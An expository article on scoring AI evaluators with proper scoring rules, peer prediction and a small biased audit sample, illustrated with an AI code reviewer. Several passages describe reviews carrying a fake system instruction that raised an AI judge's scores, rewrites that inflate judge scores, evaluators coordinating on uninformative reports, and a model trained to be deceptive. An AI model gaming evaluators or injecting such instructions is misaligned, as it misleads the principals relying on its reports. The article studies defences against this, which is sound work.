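# Scoring AI evaluators against a small trusted audit sample

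## How reports can be scored when no outcome will arrive

An AI evaluator judges work. It may grade essays, rate another model's answers, or estimate how likely a proposed change to a program is to contain a fault. The principal, the person or organisation that wants these judgements, usually cannot tell whether a report matches what the evaluator worked out, or whether the evaluator worked anything out at all. So the principal scores each report and uses the score to set, for instance, payment or the reward in training. With a good scoring rule, an evaluator that pursues a high score does best by examining each item and reporting what it finds.

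Scoring a report requires something to compare it with. A forecast of a 30% chance of rain can be compared with the next day's weather without extra work. An AI evaluator's report often has no such outcome, because nobody ever learns whether the item was good. One remedy is to have an auditor, a trusted human or AI, check a small random sample of the items. The principal can then score the evaluator's reports on those items against the auditor's verdicts.

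### Why the outcome goes missing

*Eliciting Informative Feedback*, an economics paper by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004 preprint; published in *Management Science* in 2005), lists four situations in which there is no usable outcome to compare a rating with. There may be no objective fact, as with the "quality" of a product. The fact may exist but stay private, like the number of times a machine has broken down for its owner. The report may itself decide the outcome, since an admissions officer with a veto can always make a negative rating come true. Or the fact may come out too late to motivate anyone.

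AI code review has all four problems. A review comment can't be marked pass or fail by a test the way a code patch can, as Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *CodeReviewBench*, and its usefulness is partly a private judgement by the developer who wrote the change. Of the 518,000 merged, AI-reviewed code changes they collected, more than half showed no human activity after the review. In those cases, the developer may have found the review worthless or never opened it. Expert lists of known faults don't solve this either. When several teams independently reviewed the same 50 changes, each pass found real issues that the previous one had missed, with no sign that the list was nearly complete.

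Zhang and colleagues make up for the missing outcome by counting a suggestion as useful if the developer acts on it. This gives them a great deal of data, but they concede that developers might act on easy suggestions more often than on useful ones, and that no internal consistency check would reveal this.

Hidden faults sometimes surface on their own, but this can take years. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) describes a pattern common to several studies: programmers fix a large number of faults within a week, but most of the others stay in the system for months or years. *Latent Mutants* (2025) cites a finding that real faults went undetected in the code for 90 days to 11 years. A year without a reported fault is therefore weak evidence that a change was sound. And if the evaluator flags a change and the developer rewrites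 it, nobody will see what the original would have done.

The principal could pay someone to check every item carefully, but that would remove most of the reason for using an evaluator. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that human review capacity does not grow just because a fleet of AI agents produces more patches. According to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), people still check the output of coding agents in tedious, manual ways, and automatic tests scale poorly as a substitute. The principal can therefore have only a few items checked carefully.

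### Scoring against the outcome

Suppose for the moment that the outcome does arrive. Write y = 1 if a code change has a fault and y = 0 if it has none, and let a be the probability of a fault that the evaluator reports. The quadratic rule gives the report the score

S(a, y) = 1 − (a − y)².

A report of 0.9 scores 0.99 on a faulty change and 0.19 on a sound one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the rule to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that forecasters could not improve by reporting dishonestly. They write it as a penalty, (a − y)², which the forecaster tries to keep small. Negating the penalty and adding 1 turns it into a reward without changing which report is best.

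The property that matters is strict propriety. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. For the quadratic rule the proof takes two lines. Let q be the evaluator's true belief that the change is faulty. Its expected score is

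q[1 − (1 − a)²] + (1 − q)[1 − a²]

= 1 − q(1 − q) − (a − q)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero exactly when a = q. An evaluator with a belief of 0.3 has an expected score of 0.79 if it reports 0.3, 0.75 if it reports 0.5, and 0.70 if it reports 0.

Some sensible-looking scores, such as the plain distance score 1 − |a − y|, reward dishonest reports. If an evaluator's belief is 0.3, its expected score is 0.58 for reporting 0.3 and 0.70 for reporting zero, so it does best by hiding all its doubt. A principal who used this score would receive 10,000 confident verdicts instead of usable probabilities.

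The formula also shows that the quadratic rule rewards care only slightly. Suppose one change in ten is faulty. An evaluator that reads nothing can report 0.1 every time and expect a score of 0.91. Another reads enough to sort the changes into two equal piles, one with a 2% chance of a fault and one with 18%. If it reports those figures, it can expect 0.9164. The gain is only 0.0064 per report, and reading takes effort. Miller and colleagues solve this by multiplying every score by a constant. Honest reports still have the highest expected score, and a large enough multiplier makes the gain from examining an item exceed the effort. In this example, the multiplier has to be more than 156 times the effort of reading one change, measured in the same units as the score.

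When an evaluator's score depends only on its own report and the outcome, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever other evaluators do. Lehmann's (2025) review of more than 25 scoring schemes, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, adds one condition, that the evaluator must be risk-neutral. A risk-neutral evaluator cares about its average score and not about how widely scores vary around that average.

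### Scoring against a peer

Without an outcome, the principal can still compare evaluators with one another. The simplest way is output agreement, which rewards two players when their answers match. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) uses the example of the ESP game, which showed two people online the same picture and gave them points whenever both typed the same word. The game collected labels for over a hundred million images, but it favoured obvious labels, because a player who recognises a woodcock is more likely to match by typing "bird". Waggoner and Chen prove that an honest-looking equilibrium of such a game yields only common knowledge, meaning what both players know, know that the other knows, and so on.

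This is close to the worst possible bias for detecting hidden faults. Most code changes are sound. An evaluator that finds a subtle fault will often expect its peer to have missed it, so answering "sound" gives it the best chance of matching the peer's answer.

Peer prediction, the method of Miller and colleagues, removes that particular incentive. The rater only reports what she saw, and the principal does all the calculation. He has to know in advance how common good products are and how often good and bad ones please a rater. From the report, he computes the probability that a second person, the reference rater, will report a good experience. He then scores the first rater by applying a strictly proper scoring rule to that probability and the reference rater's actual report.

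In their worked example half of all products are of high quality. A high-quality product gives a good experience 85% of the time, a low-quality one 45% of the time. A rater who has just had a bad experience should still think it 54% likely that the next rater will have a good one, so a reward for matching would lead her to report "good". Under peer prediction a report of "bad" enters her for a forecast of 54%, which is her real belief, while "good" enters her for 71%. The quadratic rule gives her 0.75 on average for the first and 0.72 for the second. (Miller and colleagues do the sum with a logarithmic rule, and honesty wins there too.)

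All of this assumes that the reference rater is honest. Miller and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that it is each player's best strategy, given what that player has seen, as long as all the others report honestly. This is a much weaker guarantee than dominance, because it gives an evaluator a reason to be honest only if the evaluator expects its peers to be honest.

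Suppose every rater in the example says "good" every time, without trying the product. A report of "good" still counts as a 71% forecast that the reference rater will say "good", and because the reference rater does, the score is 0.92. A rater who instead reports a bad experience gets 0.78 for that report, so no one gains by deviating. Always saying "good" is therefore also an equilibrium. It scores higher than honesty, which averages 0.78, and saves raters the work of trying the product. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) treats such higher-scoring untruthful equilibria as the major problem with the method, and proposes a modified version in which truth-telling scores higher than any of them.

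Waggoner and Chen show that, under very weak conditions, every scheme that scores reports only against other reports has an uninformative equilibrium, in which no evaluator's report depends on what that evaluator observed. If nobody else's report carries information about the item, an evaluator gains nothing by putting information into its own. Redesigning the scheme can change the scores evaluators receive in this equilibrium, but it can hardly eliminate the equilibrium.

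People do find these equilibria. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which paid online workers played a minimal peer-prediction game over many rounds. They soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid more, while a control group on a flat fee reported more truthfully. Lehmann notes that the game made collusion unusually easy. Honest reporting also took no effort, which favored the flat fee. Still, the result was in the direction the theory predicts.

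Interest in the method has revived with language models, since strong supervision of their hardest work is often unavailable. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) score a model's answer by how much it improves the prediction that a third model, the expert, makes of another model's answer. If all the models give one fixed answer and the expert knows it, its prediction cannot improve and the score is zero, so this empty pattern is no longer rewarded. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium in which every model earns at least as much as in any other, provided that all the models start from the same prior beliefs. They call this assumption unrealistic and relax it for large and diverse groups. They also used the score as a training reward for a model with 8 billion parameters that earlier training had made deceptive, and recovered most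 of the lost truthfulness. It is a separate and disputed question whether peer comparison reduces the number of audits a principal needs.

### The running example

The example used from here on is an AI evaluator that reads 10,000 code changes and reports, for each one, the probability, a, that it has a hidden fault. After the reports are in, the principal draws 300 changes at random and sends them to an auditor. The audit rate p, the chance that any given report is checked, is 300/10,000, or 3%. The auditor gives each of the 300 changes a verdict z, which is 1 if the auditor flags it as faulty and 0 if the auditor passes it.

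The auditor passes 20% of faulty changes, so e1 = 0.2, and flags 10% of sound ones, so e0 = 0.1. Its informativeness is d = 1 − e1 − e0 = 0.7. A perfect auditor would have d = 1. An auditor that flagged faulty and sound changes equally often would have d = 0, and its verdicts would not help distinguish the two, however confidently it stated them.

Even with a d of 0.7, more than half of the auditor's flags can be false alarms. If one change in ten is faulty, the sample will contain about 30 faulty changes and 270 sound ones, and the auditor will flag about 24 of the faulty changes and 27 of the sound ones.

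The principal now has three things to score a report against. The first is the outcome y. Scoring against it makes honesty the dominant strategy, but the outcome arrives, if at all, only for faults that surface. The second is a peer's report, which the principal can get for all 10,000 changes by running a second evaluator. Scoring against a peer's report gives an evaluator reason to be honest only if its peers are honest too.

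The third is a trusted reference signal, here the auditor's verdict z. Miller and colleagues note in a footnote that a principal with independent information could pay raters for predicting it, and that this would be easier to run than their own method. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) develops the idea for students who grade one another's essays. A teaching assistant marks some of the essays, and the student graders earn a reward for agreeing with those marks and a constant amount for each essay that no assistant has marked. No grader's reward depends on another grader's reports, so honesty can again be a dominant strategy.

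Lehmann explains that rare checks do not change the evaluator's best report, because a small chance of a check only multiplies the expected score by a constant. They do reduce the penalty for misreporting. An evaluator that believes the probability of a fault is 0.3 but reports zero loses 0.09 in expected score when every report is scored against the truth, and 0.0027 when 3% of reports are audited. The principal can offset this by scaling the scores up. An auditor's errors are harder to deal with, because the evaluator's best report is then its best prediction of the auditor's verdict. That prediction equals its belief about the fault only if the verdicts are right on average.

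## What makes a reference signal fit to score against

A trusted auditor has to meet four conditions, and meeting any three does not guarantee the fourth. The verdict must depend on whether the change is faulty. It must be unbiased, or the principal must know its bias. The auditor must not gain from giving one verdict rather than another. And to someone who already knows whether the change is faulty, the verdict should give no information about anything else the evaluator saw.

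### Four ways to fail

Economists call a signal's dependence on the truth stochastic relevance. An auditor has it when its informativeness d is not 0. An auditor that flags one change in ten at random lacks it, even if the principal knows how it flags, the auditor has no stake in the result, and the flags are unrelated to what the evaluator saw. If one change in ten is faulty, even the total number of flags looks right. But the evaluator's best report against this auditor is 0.1 for every change, so it has no reason to open any of them.

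Suppose the auditor does respond to faults, but the principal doesn't know how often it errs. The evaluator predicts a flag with probability 0.73. If the auditor has the error rates of the running example, the evaluator is 90% sure of a fault, because 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. If the auditor instead passes 10% of faulty changes and flags 30% of sound ones, the same prediction means the evaluator is only 72% sure. The principal can't tell these cases apart. A bias of known size does much less harm, because the principal can correct for it.

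The reference rater in Miller and colleagues' method falls short only because she has a stake. As long as everyone is honest, her report depends on the product's quality, the principal knows how often she errs, and her errors are independent of the first rater's. But she earns a score too, which is why honesty in that method is only an equilibrium. A principal who owes the evaluator money and supplies the verdict himself also has a stake. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, score experts against the principal's private signal and have to assume that the principal reveals it truthfully.

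Conditional independence is the easiest condition to overlook, because a failure need not show up in the auditor's overall error rates. Suppose the auditor passes exactly those faulty changes that come with a long, tidy set of tests, and that these make up 20% of all faulty changes. Then e1 is still 0.2, the principal knows it, and the auditor has no axe to grind. But the evaluator can see the tests too. When it finds an undeniable fault in a change with tidy tests, it knows the auditor will pass it, and its best report is 0. A principal who knew only the average error rates would take this for one of the safest changes in the batch. (Two AI systems may well share blind spots of this kind, which a later section takes up.)

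### The quadratic rule with a proxy

How much bias can a score tolerate? Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, have an exact answer for the quadratic rule. They wanted to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome, for instance on whether humans will have travelled to Mars by 2030. In place of the outcome they use a proxy, which is any number z between 0 and 1 whose distribution depends on the true probability. It could be an auditor's verdict of 0 or 1, or someone else's forecast of 0.6. The score is

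S(a, z) = 1 − (a − z)².

Let q be the true probability of a fault. The model assumes that the evaluator knows q and how the proxy behaves, but not what value the proxy will take. In practice, q is the evaluator's best estimate. The theorem is that the rule is strictly proper exactly when the mean of z, given q, equals q for every value of q.

The proof is short. Let m be the mean of z given q, and v its variance. The average squared distance between a fixed number and a random one is the variance plus the squared distance to the mean, so the expected score is

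1 − v − (a − m)².

The report a appears only in the last term, so the single best report is a = m. The honest report is therefore always best if m = q for every q, but any evaluator whose belief q differs from m does strictly better by reporting m.

The proxy's variance lowers the score but does not change which report is best. A proxy can therefore be very noisy, and may never equal the true probability q, as long as it is right on average. The outcome itself is such a proxy, since it is always 0 or 1 but its mean is q.

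The proxy's mean matters because the quadratic rule elicits means. Witkowski and colleagues point out that a rule that elicits medians would need a proxy with the right median. The plain distance score 1 − |a − z| is such a rule. It made evaluators hide their doubts when z was 0 or 1, but it would work with a proxy whose median was q.

### How well a proxy did on real forecasts

Witkowski and colleagues tested their rule on one season of data from the Good Judgment Project, which collected forecasts of geopolitical events for the US intelligence community. The data contained 5,728 forecasts by 426 forecasters on 98 questions. They had no trusted auditor, so they built the proxy from the forecasts. They averaged all the forecasts on a question and pushed the average away from 0.5, so that 0.7 became 0.84. This makes sense if forecasters hold different evidence. In their example, two people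 who each see one private coin flip both arrive at 68%, while someone who had seen both flips would be at about 76%.

They checked how reliably the proxy picks the better of two forecasters, using 210 pairs with at least 60 questions in common. For each pair, they set aside 30 questions and used the real outcomes to determine who had done better on them. They then picked a winner on up to 30 other questions, once with the proxy and once with the outcomes. At 30 questions, the winner picked with the proxy matched the set-aside result 65% of the time, compared with 71% for the winner picked with the outcomes.

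Thirty questions is a small sample, so the set-aside result is sometimes wrong too. Allowing for this, Witkowski and colleagues estimate that the proxy identifies the better forecaster with probability 0.73, and the outcomes with probability 0.82. With four questions or fewer, the proxy was slightly more accurate, probably because single outcomes are very noisy. On one question, the best score goes to whoever leaned furthest towards the side that happened to come up.

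This is a good result for a score that is available immediately, but it concerns measurement, not incentives, because nobody in the tournament was trying to earn a proxy score. Witkowski and colleagues also acknowledge that their proxy is probably a little biased, and that a proxy made from the participants' own forecasts brings back the untruthful equilibria of peer prediction.

Lehmann reviews some evidence on incentives from later experiments. Atanasov and colleagues (2025) found that proxy scoring made people's forecasts of rare events more accurate than when they were simply asked for forecasts, and that it worked about as well as scoring against the outcome. Karger and colleagues (2021) gave ten forecasting tasks to 1,284 people recruited online. They told one group that it would earn most by predicting the answers of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts. This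 group spent as much time and consulted as many sources as a group scored on the real outcomes, and its forecasts were slightly less accurate, though the difference was not statistically significant. The superforecasters came close to being trusted auditors, because participants could assume that they were better informed and the superforecasters' own rewards depended on the real outcomes. Lehmann still considers the evidence for this family of methods sparse and weak.

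### Asking for the truth or for the auditor's verdict

The auditor in the running example is biased. If the evaluator's belief is q, the chance of a flag is

(1 − e1)q + e0(1 − q) = 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.7q,

and by the theorem this is also the evaluator's best report if the principal scores it directly against z. A belief of 0.9 becomes a report of 0.73. Certainty of a fault becomes 0.8, and certainty that there is none becomes 0.1. The only belief that comes through unchanged is one third.

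These distortions mislead a principal who takes the reports at face value. If one change in ten is faulty, the reports average 0.17, so he expects 1,700 faulty changes among the 10,000 instead of 1,000. If he holds back every change with a reported probability above 0.75, he releases changes that the evaluator is 90% sure are faulty. The evaluator also has less reason to read carefully. When the principal scored it against the truth, it gained 0.0064 per report by sorting changes into a 2% pile and an 18% pile, but against this auditor it gains only 0.0031.

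The principal asks for the truth, but his score rewards a different answer. He can correct the score so that the truth scores best, as the next section explains, or he can keep the score and instead ask for the probability that the auditor would flag the change.

Wang and Pfeiffer consider a company (the principal) that must choose between two product lines. It will never find out how the rejected product would have sold, so it can't score forecasts about that product. Existing decision markets deal with this by sometimes choosing the worse-looking option at random. In Wang and Pfeiffer's scheme, the experts instead forecast the principal's own noisy signal about the products, and the principal then uses both the forecasts and the signal to choose a product. They simulated this with learning agents whose signals were right two times out of three. After about five million training steps, the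 principal chose as well as a calculation that had access to every signal.

It is easy to confuse the probability that the product is good with the probability that the principal's signal is favourable. In the paper's worked example, an expert who has seen one favourable signal reports 0.67, which is the right probability that the product is good. The probability that the principal's signal is also favourable is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.56.

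A forecast of the verdict is sometimes good enough. If the principal only wants to send back the 500 riskiest changes, he needs a ranking, and 0.1 + 0.7q puts the changes in the same order as q. If he knows the error rates, he can convert a forecast of 0.73 back to a belief of (0.73 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.9. He may also want to know the verdict itself, for instance when deciding whether a change is ready to go to audit.

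Ranking and conversion both work only if the auditor's error rates are the same whatever the evaluator saw. Suppose the auditor misses 70% of faults in cryptographic code and 20% elsewhere. An evaluator that is certain of a fault in cryptographic code should forecast a flag with probability 0.3. For ordinary code with a 50% chance of a fault, it should forecast 0.45, so the certain fault ranks below the uncertain one. An evaluator scored on how well it forecasts the auditor's flags also has no reason to tell the principal about faults the auditor can't see.

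### A better-informed participant as the reference

A principal without an auditor might still be able to score participants against someone who knows more than they do. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, design a market around this idea. Agents arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier predictions, adds what it knows privately, and reports a new probability. After every report, the market closes with some small probability. The last prediction, r, then stands in for the outcome. An agent that moved the market's prediction from b to a receives

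r log(a/b) + (1 − r) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

With natural logarithms, an agent that moves the prediction from 0.1 to 0.5 gains 1.17 if the final prediction is 0.8, and loses 0.37 if it is 0.1. The last k agents receive a flat fee instead of this score.

The flat fee is there because an agent's immediate successors make poor references. The next agent sees the report and partly believes it, so by exaggerating, an agent can pull its own reference towards a confident prediction, which raises its reward. Hiding the report doesn't solve the problem, because the agent then does best to shade its prediction towards what everyone believed at the start. Srinivasan and colleagues' solution is to give the reference at least k further pieces of independent information, which wash out the influence of any one report. Let Δ be the gap between an agent's belief and the last prediction it should expect. They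 prove that

|Δ| ≤ ¼ [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] (1 − δ)^k.

Here η is the smallest probability of any signal an agent might see. The quantity 1 − δ measures how much the signals from faulty and sound changes overlap, and equals 1 if they are indistinguishable. For agents that read code as accurately as the auditor in the running example, η is 0.1 and 1 − δ is 0.71, so every two additional agents halve the bound. A related formula in the paper gives a k large enough to make honesty strictly best, which is 10 for these agents.

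Assumptions about all the participants replace trust in an auditor. The agents must start from the same prior beliefs, reason perfectly, and know this about one another, and their signals must be independent given the truth. Honesty is then an equilibrium at every point in the sequence (a perfect Bayesian equilibrium), which is weaker than a dominant strategy. Uninformative equilibria also exist, but agents earn nothing in them because repeating the previous prediction doesn't improve on it.

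The scheme is weakest at the last agents, because a flat fee removes their reason to lie but also their reason to do any work. The theory does not account for the effort that work takes. Srinivasan and colleagues mention that a principal who has k trusted agents could put them at the end. With k = 10, the 300 audits of the running example would cover 30 code changes. Their paper is purely theoretical, and they call empirical tests the most important next step.

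### Scoring a written review against a trusted one

Code reviewers and auditors usually write sentences. *ElicitationGPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) reduces the comparison of two texts to a comparison of numbers. It studies university courses where students review one another's homework, and uses the instructor's review of the same homework as the reference.

A language model first condenses the instructor's reviews of one assignment into a list of points, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct. It then marks each review as agreeing with a point, disagreeing with it or not mentioning it. The prior for each point is the share of instructor reviews that agree with it. A proper scoring rule then compares the marks for the student's review with those for the instructor's.

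Suppose the base case is correct in nine submissions out of ten. Under the version of the V-shaped rule in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a student reviewer who says nothing about the base case scores 0.5. If the base case is wrong, a reviewer scores 1 for saying so and 0 for calling it correct. If it is correct, a reviewer scores 0.56 for saying so and 0.44 for claiming an error. A reviewer who hasn't read the submission has an expected score of 0.5 whatever she writes. The rule gives its largest reward for finding an unusual mistake, which is also what a principal wants from a code reviewer.

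If the language model reads every text correctly, honest reviews earn the highest expected score. Wu and Hartline also prove that, even when the model makes mistakes, a student who hasn't looked at the homework can't expect to score higher than she would by writing "I don't know", however she words her review. This is because her text is fixed before one of the instructor's reviews is randomly selected to score it against. According to Lu and colleagues, honesty remains optimal as long as the model reads the instructor's reviews correctly and mistakes a student's claim for its opposite less than half the time.

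The proof for honest reviewers also assumes that they either know the truth about a point or know nothing beyond the prior. This assumption is reasonable for a student who has or hasn't spotted a mistake, but poor for an evaluator that is 70% sure. The method also needs many reference reviews on the same list of points. Homework supplies these because a whole class answers the same question, but 10,000 code changes may have little in common.

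Effortless remarks are a further difficulty, because a comment about length or clarity can still match the instructor's. Wu and Hartline group the points into topics and score only the two topics with the most points, assuming these take the most work to judge. With this filter, students' average scores had rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.65 with their overall grades in three courses, compared with 0.47 to 0.55 for the instructor's own scores for the reviews. The courses had only 12 to 24 students each, so the difference could be due to chance.

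A simpler method is to give a language model both reviews and ask for a score. In two of the three courses, this method matched the instructor's scores better than ElicitationGPT did, but it was easy to manipulate. When Wu and Hartline added a fake system instruction to the students' reviews, asking for a slightly higher score, the scores rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the prompt warned the model about such tricks.

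A principal can choose a proper scoring rule to match the instructor's judgement more closely. Lu and colleagues searched among proper rules for the one that best fitted the instructor's scores, which in effect gives more weight to the points the instructor cares about. The fitted rule's correlation with those scores was 0.72, compared with 0.29 for the unfitted rule.

*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison on reviews, summaries and answers to questions. The researchers rewrote texts without adding information, for instance by appending filler or making every claim sound stronger. Four AI judges, all models from 2025 or earlier, gave the rewritten texts significantly higher scores in 18 to 26 of 30 tests. The best alternative splits the reference into single claims and asks a model whether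 the text under review supports each one. It then subtracts the same text's support for claims from an unrelated reference, so that generic praise cancels out. Rewriting did not raise this score in any of the 30 tests, even though the method used one of the same four models.

The drawback of Xu and colleagues' method was a weaker match with human ratings, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.47, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for the judges. They also tested a fixed set of tricks, while an evaluator in training would keep trying new ones. Their theory assumes that the text and the reference are independent given the task, a condition violated by the auditor with a bias toward tidy tests.

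A better comparison cannot make up for gaps in the reference. If the instructor criticises a point in some submissions but doesn't mention it in others, ElicitationGPT treats the omission as approval, so a student who reports a mistake the instructor missed loses marks. If no instructor review raises the point, it is left off the list of points to score, and the student earns nothing for it.

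## Correcting the score for the auditor's known errors

When the principal scores the evaluator directly against the auditor of the running example, an evaluator that is 90% sure of a fault does best to report 0.73. A principal who knows the auditor's error rates can remove this distortion by adjusting the score so that the auditor's errors cancel out on average. He still asks the evaluator for the probability of a fault. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) adapts this adjustment from a 2013 method by Natarajan and colleagues for training classifiers on mislabelled data.

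### Deriving the corrected score

Take any report a. It would earn S(a, 1) if the principal knew that the change was faulty and S(a, 0) if he knew that it was sound. He sees only the verdict, so he has to choose two numbers, a score R1 for when the auditor flags the change and a score R0 for when the auditor passes it. He wants the average to come out right in both cases:

(1 − e1)R1 + e1R0 = S(a, 1)

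e0R1 + (1 − e0)R0 = S(a, 0).

The first line is for a faulty change, which the auditor flags with probability 1 − e1. The second is for a sound one, which the auditor flags with probability e0. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

R1 − R0 = [S(a, 1) − S(a, 0)]/d,

and putting this back into the two lines gives the surrogate scoring rule:

R1 = [(1 − e0)S(a, 1) − e1S(a, 0)]/d

R0 = [(1 − e1)S(a, 0) − e0S(a, 1)]/d.

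In the running example, a report of 0.8 would earn 0.96 on a faulty change and 0.36 on a sound one if the principal could see the truth. The corrected scores are

R1 = (0.9 × 0.96 − 0.2 × 0.36)/0.7 = 1.131

R0 = (0.8 × 0.36 − 0.1 × 0.96)/0.7 = 0.274.

If the change is faulty, the evaluator gets the first score 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, so its average score is 0.96. If the change is sound, the percentages are 10% and 90%, and the average is 0.36.

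The corrected score is right on average for faulty changes and for sound ones, so it is also right on average for any mixture of the two. The evaluator doesn't need to know which case it is in. If its belief is q, it expects the same score it would expect against the truth, so its best report is q, whatever other evaluators do. The correction also restores the full reward for careful reading. Sorting the changes into a 2% pile and an 18% pile again gains 0.0064 per report, instead of 0.0031.

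With the quadratic rule, the correction gives the same incentives as scoring the report against (z − e0)/d instead of z, so a flag counts as 1.286 and a pass as −0.143. Neither number is a possible probability, but their expected value is q, as the theorem on unbiased proxies requires. The surrogate rule is more general, because S can be any strictly proper rule, including the logarithmic one.

The correction also works for auditors who give more than two grades. The principal then needs the probability of each verdict for each true grade, and inverts the matrix of these probabilities. Liu and colleagues give an example with three grades, in which the reference signal is right half the time and otherwise equally likely to show either of the other two grades. The corrected score is then three times the score for the grade shown, minus the scores for the other two.

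Meteorologists have the same problem when their instruments are inaccurate. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, points out that ordinary proper scores then favour good forecasts of the observation over good forecasts of the truth, and that they change whenever the quality of the observations changes. He defines "error-corrected" scores to solve both problems. The second problem matters to a principal who replaces his auditor. Suppose an evaluator is always certain and always right. Scored directly against the auditor of the running example, it averages 0.89 if one change in ten is faulty. Against an auditor with twice the error rates, it averages 0.78, and the principal might think the evaluator had got worse. The corrected score averages 1 in both cases.

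### What the correction costs

The gap between the two possible scores grows by a factor of 1/d. For a report of 0.8, it grows from 0.60 to 0.86. Liu and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score for a fixed report as

Pr(z = 1) Pr(z = 0) [S(a, 1) − S(a, 0)]²/d².

If the evaluator believes 0.8 and reports 0.8, the standard deviation of its score is 0.24 against the truth and 0.41 against the auditor. The increase is much larger for changes that are almost certainly sound, which make up most of the 10,000. At a belief of 0.02, the standard deviation rises from 0.13 to 0.44, so the variance is more than ten times as large. This is because such changes are nearly always sound, but the auditor still flags about one in nine of them.

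The noise gets much worse as the auditor gets weaker. With error rates of 0.45 each, d is 0.1, and a report of 0.8 earns 3.66 after a flag and −2.34 after a pass. The average is still 0.96 for a faulty change, but a single score is almost useless for judging the report. At d = 0 the formula divides by zero, and no other formula would do better, because the verdict is then unrelated to the truth. A negative d is harmless if the principal knows it, because the formula in effect reverses the auditor's verdicts. An auditor that is predictably wrong is then as useful as one that is right equally often.

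Corrected scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In the running example they range from −0.286 to 1.286, which are the scores for reports of 0 and 1 on a change that the auditor flags. A principal who dislikes negative payments can add the same constant to every score without changing incentives, but he can't simply cut off the extremes. If he capped scores at 1, a report above 0.68 would earn no more after a flag than a report of 0.68 would, and it would earn less after a pass. Likewise, a report below 0.26 would earn no more after a pass than a report of 0.26 would, and it would earn less after a flag. No evaluator would therefore report more than 0.68 or less than 0.26, however sure it was.

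Fines may be a simpler way to keep an evaluator honest, but only if verification is perfect. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) studies agents who report their competence to a principal who verifies only some of them. With perfect verification, the principal can punish anyone whose result falls short of the report. These penalties fail when verification is noisy, because even a truthful agent can have a bad result and be punished for it. In code review, for example, an evaluator that correctly passed 100 sound changes would face about ten fines because of the auditor's errors. The paper uses proper scoring rules instead when verification is noisy.

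### When the assumed error rates are wrong

The principal never knows the error rates exactly. If he uses the wrong ones in the formula, he is scoring the report against (z − assumed e0)/(assumed d). The evaluator's best report is the mean of that quantity:

best report = [Pr(z = 1) − assumed e0]/(assumed d),

or the nearest value between 0 and 1 if the result falls outside that range.

Suppose the principal assumes that the auditor passes 10% of faulty changes, when it really passes 20%. The assumed d is then 0.8. An evaluator that is 90% sure of a fault expects a flag with probability 0.73, so its best report is (0.73 − 0.1)/0.8, or about 0.79. At every level of belief, the best report is one-eighth lower than the belief, so a principal who adds up the reports expects 875 faulty changes instead of 1,000. If he instead overestimates the rate and assumes that e1 is 0.3, an evaluator does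 best to report certainty whenever its belief is above 0.86.

Mistakes about e0 do more damage in this batch because they mostly affect the reports on sound changes. If the principal assumes that e0 is 0.05 instead of 0.1, the best report for a belief of 2% is 8.5%, and the reports add up to 1,600 faulty changes. If he assumes 0.15, the best report for every belief below 7% is zero, so the evaluator has no reason to distinguish a change that is almost certainly sound from one with a 6% chance of a fault.

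These mistakes have a larger effect when the auditor is weak, because the formula divides them by the assumed d, which is then small. For the auditor whose error rates are both 0.45, if we assume an e0 of 0.40, an evaluator that is certain a change is sound should report 0.33. With the running example's auditor, an equally large mistake moves that report only to 0.07.

Liu and colleagues prove that if both assumed rates are within ε of the true ones, and ε is at most a quarter of d, no quadratic score is off by more than 12ε/d². This bound is loose. In the case where the principal took e1 to be 0.1, it allows an error of 2.4, but the largest actual error in any score is 0.16.

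They also show that small mistakes do no harm if evaluators can only report in fixed steps, because the honest report stays strictly best as long as the distortion is too small to make a neighbouring step better. Larger steps allow larger mistakes. If reports are whole percentages, an evaluator that is certain a change is sound will still report 0 only if the principal's figure for e0 is less than about 0.0035 too low. He would need about 7,300 sound changes with known answers just to get the standard error of e0 that low. With steps of ten percentage points, he would need about 66. Coarse reports contain less information, but the principal may lose little if he only sorts changes into a few groups.

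### Where the error rates come from

The most direct way to estimate the auditor's error rates is to mix changes with known answers into the audit sample without telling the auditor. The principal then calculates the fraction of faulty changes the auditor passes (e1) and the fraction of sound changes the auditor flags (e0). With 50 faulty and 50 sound changes, the standard error is about 0.06 for e1 and 0.04 for e0.

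Sampling error aside, the faults a principal knows about may be easier to spot than the hidden ones he worries about, because somebody has already found them or deliberately inserted them. In that case his figure for e1 is too low. Changes known to be sound are also hard to find, since a fault can stay hidden for years. And an auditor who recognises the planted changes may check them more carefully.

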